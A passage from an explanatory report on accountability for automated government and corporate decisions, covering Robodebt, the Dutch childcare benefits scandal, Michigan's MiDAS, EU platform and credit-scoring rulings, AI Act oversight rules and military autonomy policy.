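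| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not make contact | Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
| Early 2017 | Newspapers reported wrong debts and a suicide | Ministers attacked the critics and denied that the system had changed |
| Over several years | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings |
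| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found the averaging unlawful | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion | In November, the government stopped raising debts solely on averages |

The error therefore lasted about four and a half years from the first pilot, and officials had received legal advice against it before they began. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid", a set of business rules that stayed in place until someone changed them. Anyone who understood the averaging rule could predict its effect on a person with uneven earnings, so Matthias's argument that makers cannot foresee a learning machine's behaviour does not excuse these officials.

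The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a chance to stop Robodebt in 2017. The commission found that Social Services tried to conceal critical information from him. The department sent him new advice supporting income averaging but left out the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, it gave him a false explanation of why the two differed. Human Services staff also contributed a good deal to his report, which concluded that the debts the scheme raised were accurate, given the available information. For years afterwards, ministers and officials cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

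Ben Green proposes moving the main check on government algorithms from individual reviewers to institutions. An institution can also help defend a bad system if it relies on the agency it oversees for its information. The royal commission succeeded where the Ombudsman failed largely because it could compare what officials told outsiders with what they had written to each other.

### Money, misconduct and corruption findings

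About 526,000 people received a debt notice, according to Information Age. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. The commission knew of several suicides among people with alleged debts, but neither department had examined the whole scheme in response.

Recipients brought a class action, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the money as interest owed to group members. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, using evidence the royal commission had uncovered. The court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports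 about 125,000 registered claimants, or an average of $3,800 each. Claimants who choose an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until mid-2028.

The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Officials had expected the package that contained the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. While the scheme was still running, it became clear that it would never save as much as promised. Officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and the department had to take on many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

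Investigations of individuals took longer and had modest results. The public service commissioner found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, committed 12 of these breaches. Parliament had to clarify the law in August 2024 before the commissioner could investigate former department heads. ACOSS, the main association of Australian welfare groups, pointed out that he could not punish Campbell or her successor, Renée Leon, because both had left the public service. They must disclose the findings if they apply to work for the government again.

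The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate, saying that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a penalty, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. An independent inspector then found that the NACC's head had not properly stepped aside despite knowing one of the six. A fresh review led the NACC to start an investigation in April 2025.

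The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on the Robodebt referrals in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) calls both cases serious corrupt conduct. The Commission cleared the other four people, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corruption.

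As Minister for Social Services, Morrison had agreed to the scheme's development, and the royal commission concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison maintains that the later investigation also cleared him of this. The two bodies asked partly different questions, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. A million documents did not settle what everyone had understood at the time.

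Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that prosecutors could not use key admissions the two had made during the investigation, and that the rest of the evidence was too weak to prove a crime. Powers to compel evidence can therefore help the public learn what happened without making anyone easier to convict. That may satisfy victims who mainly want an explanation, but it offers very little to those who want punishment.

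### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Staff at the Dutch tax authority continued to decide cases after the authority introduced a risk model, but they had little basis for questioning the model's selections. From 2013, the authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, and an employee reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the employee received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An employee who knows only that an application scored highly may search the file until something looks wrong.

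Until 2018, the model used Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, so two families with the same income and childcare could receive different scores because of a parent's nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority did not need the information to assess the risk.

A high score led to financial ruin only because people at the tax authority applied a second rule, which treated entitlement as all or nothing. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill or could not produce a document, the authority could demand the entire year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported this reading of the law until October 2019.

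The model was also only part of the scandal. Investigators suspected certain childcare agencies of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used them, without scoring each family. Better software would not have helped those parents, because officials had decided to treat them as a group.

In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated 232 of these families too harshly, and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo that year. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. The report criticised the government, but also parliament for passing the strict law and the courts for upholding it.

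The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that returned its prime minister, Mark Rutte, to office. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, citing state immunity for the tax authority and finding no evidence of crimes by particular officials. The data protection authority, also a state body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Tens of thousands of parents became eligible for at least €30,000 each in compensation.

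### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan automated fraud accusations as well as debts. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud, which claims examiners had previously decided. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's pay evenly over a longer period, in this case three months, so someone who truthfully reported no income for one week could appear to have lied.

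The system sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, the system classified them by default as having committed fraud, even though fraud normally requires an intent to deceive. The agency could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take it from their wages and tax refunds.

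In December 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported on a state review that had found 93 percent of fraud findings wrong. That review covered about 22,000 findings that the computer had made without human involvement. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gave results for a larger set:

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
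| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these shares imply about 44,000 wrong findings. The true number may be higher, because the agency was checking its own work. But some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, since people can also be overpaid because of an honest mistake.

The error rate was about half as high when employees were involved. We can't tell how much of the difference they caused, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and the cases that reached an employee may have been clearer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a similar figure for a batch of about 28,000 older fraud cases. The agency reversed 47.5 percent of those it reviewed in the first months of 2017. Employees were wrong in almost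 half of their accusations, so their involvement cannot have been an adequate safeguard.

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to make fraud findings without human involvement for about two years. In autumn 2015, the agency claimed that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state's auditor reported the following April that the agency still needed to do more to tell people why it had accused them. In 2017, the state agreed to broad reforms. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state settled that autumn for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan, equivalent to about $500 for each of the roughly 40,000 people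 it had accused, although not all of them were part of the case.

Bridge Michigan also describes an audit that criticised the agency because a later director removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. An agency punished for false accusations can overcorrect, and detecting this requires measuring both false accusations and missed fraud.

### What simple rules are enough to do

Two of these three systems applied fixed rules that a clerk could have worked through with a calculator, though philosophers often attribute the danger of automated decisions to machine learning.

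| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged cases before | Compliance officers | Tax authority staff | Claims examiners |
| Where that judgement went | To a fixed averaging rule, with recipients left to disprove the debt | Staff kept it, but without the model's reasons and under an all-or-nothing rule | To fixed rules and a questionnaire |
| How long the main error lasted | 2015 to 2019 | Until 2018 for nationality and 2019 for all-or-nothing repayment | 2013 to 2015 |
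| What happened to those in charge | Misconduct and corruption findings, but no referral to prosecutors by the anti-corruption body | The cabinet resigned; prosecutors brought no charges | The state moved the agency's director to another post |

From late 2016, Human Services sent out 20,000 letters a week, which staff could not have done by hand. It had previously carried out about that many reviews in a year. An officer might once have noticed an error by her tenth file, but now the error reached a great many people before anyone had examined a complaint. The agencies could also collect the money without first going to court. An Australian company that sent out equally bad invoices would have had to sue the people who refused to pay, and it would have lost.

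Human Services had legal duties to notice the problem. Social Security law required the government to take the tribunal's rulings into account, and the two departments had agreed on when to pass them on. But the tribunal did not publish these rulings, and no official faced consequences for ignoring them until years later. Managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the savings. An accountability gap can therefore exist even when investigators could, in principle, identify everyone who made a bad decision.

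The royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Dutch case suggests that putting people back is not enough, since Dutch parents dealt with human officials throughout.

### Where human review worked

None of these inquiries found that employees reliably caught the software's errors by checking its output. People who worked differently got the best results.

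Members of the Australian tribunal cancelled debts because they understood that average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight. They held hearings, had the power to decide, and had no savings target to meet. Their rulings protected the people who appealed, but most people never appealed, partly because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

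The commission also contrasted Robodebt with the older reviews, in which officers contacted recipients and employers. Those officers had an easier task because they handled only the files most likely to contain a large overpayment. That selection may have contributed as much to the older reviews' better results as the officers' judgement did.

Inquiries also provide little evidence of successful human review, because governments rarely appoint a royal commission to study cases in which a caseworker checked a debt by phone and cancelled it.

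The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to challenge them, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. A year after the report, IDM noted that the auditing body did not yet exist.

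### The American ban on relying solely on AI

The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement and border control, issued a directive in January 2025 that appears to forbid another system like MiDAS. Directive 139-08 bars staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. A 2026 revision keeps this ban but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk.

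The word "solely" makes the ban easy to comply with, as it does in European data protection law, because a hurried signature may be enough. The Dutch tax authority could have claimed to comply with such a rule, since an employee reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

Robodebt and MiDAS might fall outside the directive. IDM quotes a lawyer who pointed out that Robodebt was not technically AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which the revised directive cites in defining high-impact AI, excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules written by humans. The directive could therefore require a department to have human oversight of a machine-learning model that affects a few hundred people but not of a fixed formula that affects half a million.

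The revision also changed when human oversight is compulsory. The 2025 version required it for AI that affected people's safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. This covers a score that largely determines whether someone gets a benefit, but it may not cover one used only to decide whom to investigate first, which is where the Dutch model did much of its harm.

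A waiver can be sensible because an agency may need to act on an automated warning about a cyberattack before anyone can review it, and because rules written in 2025 will not fit every later system. But the department's use of AI is growing quickly. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported more than 200 uses in January 2026, nearly double the number in July 2025, with Immigration and Customs Enforcement responsible for much of the increase. The official who can grant waivers also works for the department that wants them, and the 2025 directive put the same official in charge of its AI governance, according to ExecutiveGov.

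A waiver cannot override legislation, regulations or government-wide policy, so a person who loses a benefit keeps any rights to notice and a hearing that the law gives them. The chief AI officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons for each exception. If the department does not disclose those documents, the person may have to sue before learning that an exception existed.

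## Court rulings and published figures on platforms and scoring companies

Companies make automated decisions on a far larger scale than benefit agencies do. Social networks and marketplaces delete posts, hide product listings and suspend accounts, and credit agencies score people who want a loan or a phone contract. In the European Union, platforms must publish figures about their decisions, and people can sue over some decisions that seriously affect them. Outsiders can therefore learn about automated decisions from these figures and court cases without waiting for a royal commission.

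### Twenty-one million decisions a day

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts someone's content or account must send them a *statement of reasons*. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to seek redress. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

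In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements of reasons for content moderation decisions, submitted by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. That is about 21 million a day, or 40 times the number of people who received a Robodebt notice during the entire scheme. The platforms classed 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

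If someone spent twenty seconds reviewing each decision to restrict content, the platforms would need about 14,700 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At two minutes per decision, they would need about 88,000. Those reviewers would still see none of the content the platforms had left up.

Most of the decisions are minor. Maynard, who describes the database on a personal blog, finds that Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, nearly all about product listings. The overall automation rate of 43 percent is therefore a poor guide to how a social network treats political posts. For example, if one company filed 70 percent of all statements, the overall rate would be about 43 percent whether that company automated 20 percent of its decisions and the others 97 percent, or it automated 60 percent and the others 3 percent.

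According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the database has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. If software finds a post and a moderator removes it after looking at it for two seconds, the platform can report that the decision was not fully automated. No field records how long the moderator looked or what else they could see.

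### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

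People who appeal a platform's decisions are not a random sample, so it does not follow that platforms get a third or a half of their decisions wrong. Two invented platforms illustrate this.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 7,000 | 7,000 |
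| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but only 1.5 percent of the people it wrongs appeal, compared with 15 percent at Platform A. Perhaps B hides the appeal button. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that users appeal, and *v* the share of correct decisions that they appeal, and if every appeal ends correctly, then:

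share of appeals that succeed = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*v*)

Outsiders who know the number of decisions, appeals and reversals can calculate *ew*, which is 0.3 percent for both platforms, but not *e* or *w* separately. The published figures therefore give only a minimum error rate, and even that assumes the reversals were right. A platform may also restore a post because doing so is less trouble than arguing about it.

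Reversals by outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose rulings do not bind platforms, are harder still to interpret. The centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube that it ruled on up to August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). However, it can rule for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content. The centre complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. A high reversal rate may therefore reflect platforms' failure to supply content as well as poor decisions.

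To estimate the error rate, someone would have to carefully review a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed, without seeing the original outcome. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, and they now report in a common format that the European Commission says people can check against the database. But a company that assesses its own decisions also chooses what counts as a mistake. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so a decision usually counts as correct if it follows the company's own rules.

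An appeal is also less useful if the user can't explain anything, because a reviewer who has only the original post will probably repeat the original mistake. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to let Facebook and Instagram users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It objected partly because users apparently could not attach an explanation or evidence.

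### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefit agency, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

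Article 22 covers fixed formulas like Robodebt's as well as machine learning. European judges have also made it much harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign each output.

A German bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the details and their weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The law firm TLT says the judges wanted to close this gap in protection.

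The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled against SCHUFA in CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges relied on the fact that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

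The judges based their ruling on what determines the outcome rather than who signs the letter. But they did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. The bank hardly ever departed from a low score, while the caseworker in the earlier calculation cleared 47 percent of the flags. A bank between these two might tell its staff to approve every tenth applicant with a low score, without considering any applicant individually, and then claim that it no longer draws strongly on the scores.

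The ruling also leaves the applicant dealing with both SCHUFA and the bank. SCHUFA can explain the score and correct a false record, but only the bank can lend her money, and it may not understand the score. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

### Reviewers whose involvement is symbolic

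In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that a specialised team had examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established what qualified those employees to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them.

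In a related case, the judges also applied Article 22 to Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software deducted money from drivers' earnings. They ordered Uber and Ola to disclose more about how they used drivers' data, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all of this information. Uber did not fully comply for two drivers, and a Dutch court later ordered it to pay €584,000.

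The most useful part of the Uber judgment is that Uber, rather than the driver, had to prove that its human review was meaningful. A driver can't see how his file is reviewed, so a rule that made him prove the review was empty would protect almost nobody. Uber had the records and the staff, and it lost because it did not produce convincing evidence from them. If courts treated welfare agencies the same way, an agency could not rely on a caseworker's signature and would have to show what she knew and what she was able to change. Seeded test cases would be good evidence of this.

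A company could respond by training its reviewers to write longer notes, which take little effort and can now be drafted by a language model. A failure to talk to the drivers is harder to disguise, because someone either heard the driver's side before closing his account or didn't.

### A right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the scoring company must explain to her, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her the formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that a company might tell a customer how far the outcome would have changed if her data had been different.

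If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A national law can't automatically exclude the customer's right when a trade secret is at stake.

For the farm worker, such an explanation might be that her score would have been 0.71 instead of 0.83 if her earnings had varied half as much from month to month. She would then know that seasonal work was the problem and could send in her contracts. But this explains only the score, and perhaps incompletely, because several different changes could each have brought her below the threshold. An agency might also reasonably worry about telling real fraudsters which figures to alter.

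This right depends on Article 22, so a company with a meaningful human reviewer may owe less of an explanation than one without. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. *Record Sufficiency* notes that it entitles people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision.

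### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that humans take no real part in. High-risk systems include software that assesses creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or helps authorities grant and withdraw benefits.

As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

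- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system or stop it.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check helps most if the two people examine different evidence.

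These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight and involve much more than a signature. But Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers catch a given share of errors. Making staff "aware" of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since a similar warning did not stop a discriminatory AI from influencing people's choices in the European Commission's hiring experiment.

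Companies' high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them when they adopted the AI part of a legislative package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair reason to delay penalties, but people who apply for loans in the meantime have to rely mainly on Article 22.

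### Britain loosens the rule and the EU reconsiders it

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now use software alone to make significant decisions in most cases, if they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not count as involvement in Britain either.

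The reform moves most of the protection from before the decision to after it. A bank can turn down 10,000 applicants automatically and hear from the 200 who complain. If the software is accurate and the rejection letter is clear, handling those complaints may be a better use of staff than glancing at all 10,000 files. But the people least able to complain, such as claimants in hospital, lose the most from the reform.

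The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would have reworded Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, largely agreed with this objection. The Council's presidency explained in April that its draft kept the prohibition, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

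The draft kept one part of the Commission's plan. A company can automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract, and regulators have read that word narrowly. Under the new explanatory text, the company would no longer have to show that only software could make the decision. The change makes sense for a bank that receives 50,000 applications a day. It would also help a small lender that receives ten a week, which its manager could easily read. A refused applicant would still be able to ask for human review.

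The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides reach a deal.

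### Adverts and rankings that nobody can appeal

Some profiling never produces a decision that a person could challenge. For example, when someone opens a social network, software estimates how likely they are to click on each available advert, multiplies that by what the advertiser will pay, and shows the advert with the highest result.

Suppose an employer offers €2 for each click on a job advert. The software estimates that a group of men will click 3 percent of the time and a similar group of women 2 percent, so the advert is worth 6 cents when shown to a man and 4 cents when shown to a woman. If a shoe shop's advert is worth 5 cents for everyone, the software shows every man the job advert and every woman the shoe advert. A difference of one percentage point is enough to exclude all the women, even though the employer didn't ask for men and no programmer wrote a rule about women.

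Real adverts compete in many auctions, so the split is seldom this clear. But in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues reported large differences in who saw the Facebook adverts they bought, even though they requested the same audience each time. Adverts for timber industry jobs reached an audience that was about 90 percent male, while adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85 percent female.

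A woman who was not shown the timber job advert cannot appeal, because she doesn't know it existed. Human review of each delivery would not help her, because the discrimination shows only in the totals, as in the hiring experiment. It is also unclear whether Article 22 applies. In their guidance, European data protection authorities treat most targeted advertising as too minor for the article to cover, with exceptions such as when a company exploits someone's known vulnerability.

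The AI Act lists software that places targeted job adverts as high-risk, so from December 2027 a person will have to oversee it. That person can only usefully watch totals and change settings. The same limit applies to anyone overseeing the software that ranks posts in a feed, which affects what people read far more often than deleting posts does.

### Judging the system instead of the case

The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argues that regulators have relied too heavily on individual appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises treating a platform like a court that rules on one post at a time. Platforms make too many decisions for this to work, and mistakes are inevitable at that scale. Within limits, platforms can choose whether to delete too much or too little, and which groups or languages will bear more of the errors. These choices, along with staffing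 and design, determine far more outcomes than any appeal does.

Appeals come late and reach only users who complain, and a reviewer who restores one post may leave the rule that removed it unchanged. Douek would have regulators examine the choices platforms make before any appeal. Platforms would publish their content moderation plans and report on whether they followed them. They would also separate enforcement staff from colleagues whose job is to please advertisers or politicians, and check the quality of decisions in bulk.

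The DSA adopts much of this for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their systems' risks each year, including risks to fundamental rights and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance annually. They must also offer a version of each recommendation feed not based on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

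In 2022, Meta settled with the US Justice Department, which had accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with everyone who was eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the adverts when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results. Appeals could not have achieved this, because people who were not shown an advert could not have known they had missed it.

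Bulk checks also need only a surprisingly small sample. If 5 percent of a platform's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the platform made a million decisions or a billion. But a sample that size is of little use for measuring errors in small groups. If posts in Maltese account for one decision in 1,000, the sample will contain about one of them, and the software could get half of all Maltese posts wrong without the auditor noticing. An auditor has to decide in advance which groups to sample separately, and may overlook some, such as people with seasonal earnings.

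Audits can also go wrong because platforms choose and pay their auditors, although the DSA forbids fees that depend on the result. Platforms also write their own risk assessments, and can describe a risk at length without measuring it. Outside researchers need data to test these claims. The Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 against TikTok and Meta also concerned researchers' access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

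### What appeals can do that audits can't

An audit that finds an error rate of 2 percent may reassure the regulator, but it doesn't help a seller whose account the platform closed by mistake. She needs someone to hear her, correct the record and let her trade again. Douek's argument is strongest where each decision matters little or where the harm is visible only in the totals, and much weaker where a single decision can take away someone's livelihood, as happened to Uber's drivers.

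| Decision | What an appeal can do | What an audit can do |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace hides a listing | Restore it, if the seller bothers to complain | Measure the error rate for each type of product |
| A credit agency gives a low score | Correct a false record | Test whether the score predicts default equally well for different groups |
| A ride-hailing company dismisses a driver for fraud | Hear the driver's account and restore the work | Find out whether reviewers ever disagree with the software, and are right to |
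| A social network shows a job advert mostly to men | Nothing, because the women never learn of it | Measure the imbalance and require a correction |

Individual appeals also reveal problems that auditors did not know to look for. The farm worker can point out that the model treats late wages as hidden income, which auditors' sampling plans might not have tested. Australia's tribunal members spotted the fault in Robodebt through such appeals.

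A regulator could require a company to search for similar cases whenever a reversal exposes a faulty rule. If a bad rule has closed 1,000 accounts and ten sellers win appeals, the search would find the other 990. Every reversal could then become expensive, which would give companies a reason to resist the requirement and might lead them to reject good appeals. An auditor would therefore need to sample the rejected appeals.

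## What military rules, UN texts and supplier contracts require

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so its rules on human oversight do not apply to military targeting systems. The law of war applies to such systems but has no specific rules on autonomy or software. More specific limits appear in defence ministries' orders to their own staff, in texts that states negotiate at the UN, and in contracts with software suppliers. Most of these mention human judgment or control, but they permit very different things.

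### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a munition over a chosen valley for two hours may therefore comply without approving any individual strike.

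The 2023 version also sets more specific requirements. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

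Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden missile attacks are exempt from this senior review if they target objects and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only what an operator has selected, are also exempt, even if the operator selected the target in seconds from a software-generated list. The review therefore does not cover strikes like the one on the school in Minab. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

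The directive is internal policy, so a later defence secretary can rewrite it and victims cannot sue under it. Congress has mostly asked for information. A law of December 2024 requires regular reports until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act. It would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Such a law would bind future secretaries, but its effect on autonomous weapons would depend on whether authorising a launch counts as authorising each death that follows.

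France's policy sounds stricter, but it also relies on the word "appropriate". According to AFP's *‘A moral red line’?*, France insists on a human in the decision-making loop and bans lethal autonomous weapons, but permits "partially autonomous" ones. A French admiral said that a commander always keeps "appropriate control", and that what this involves depends on the system and the situation. In both countries, the armed forces largely decide what "appropriate" means.

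### The UN draft of December 2025

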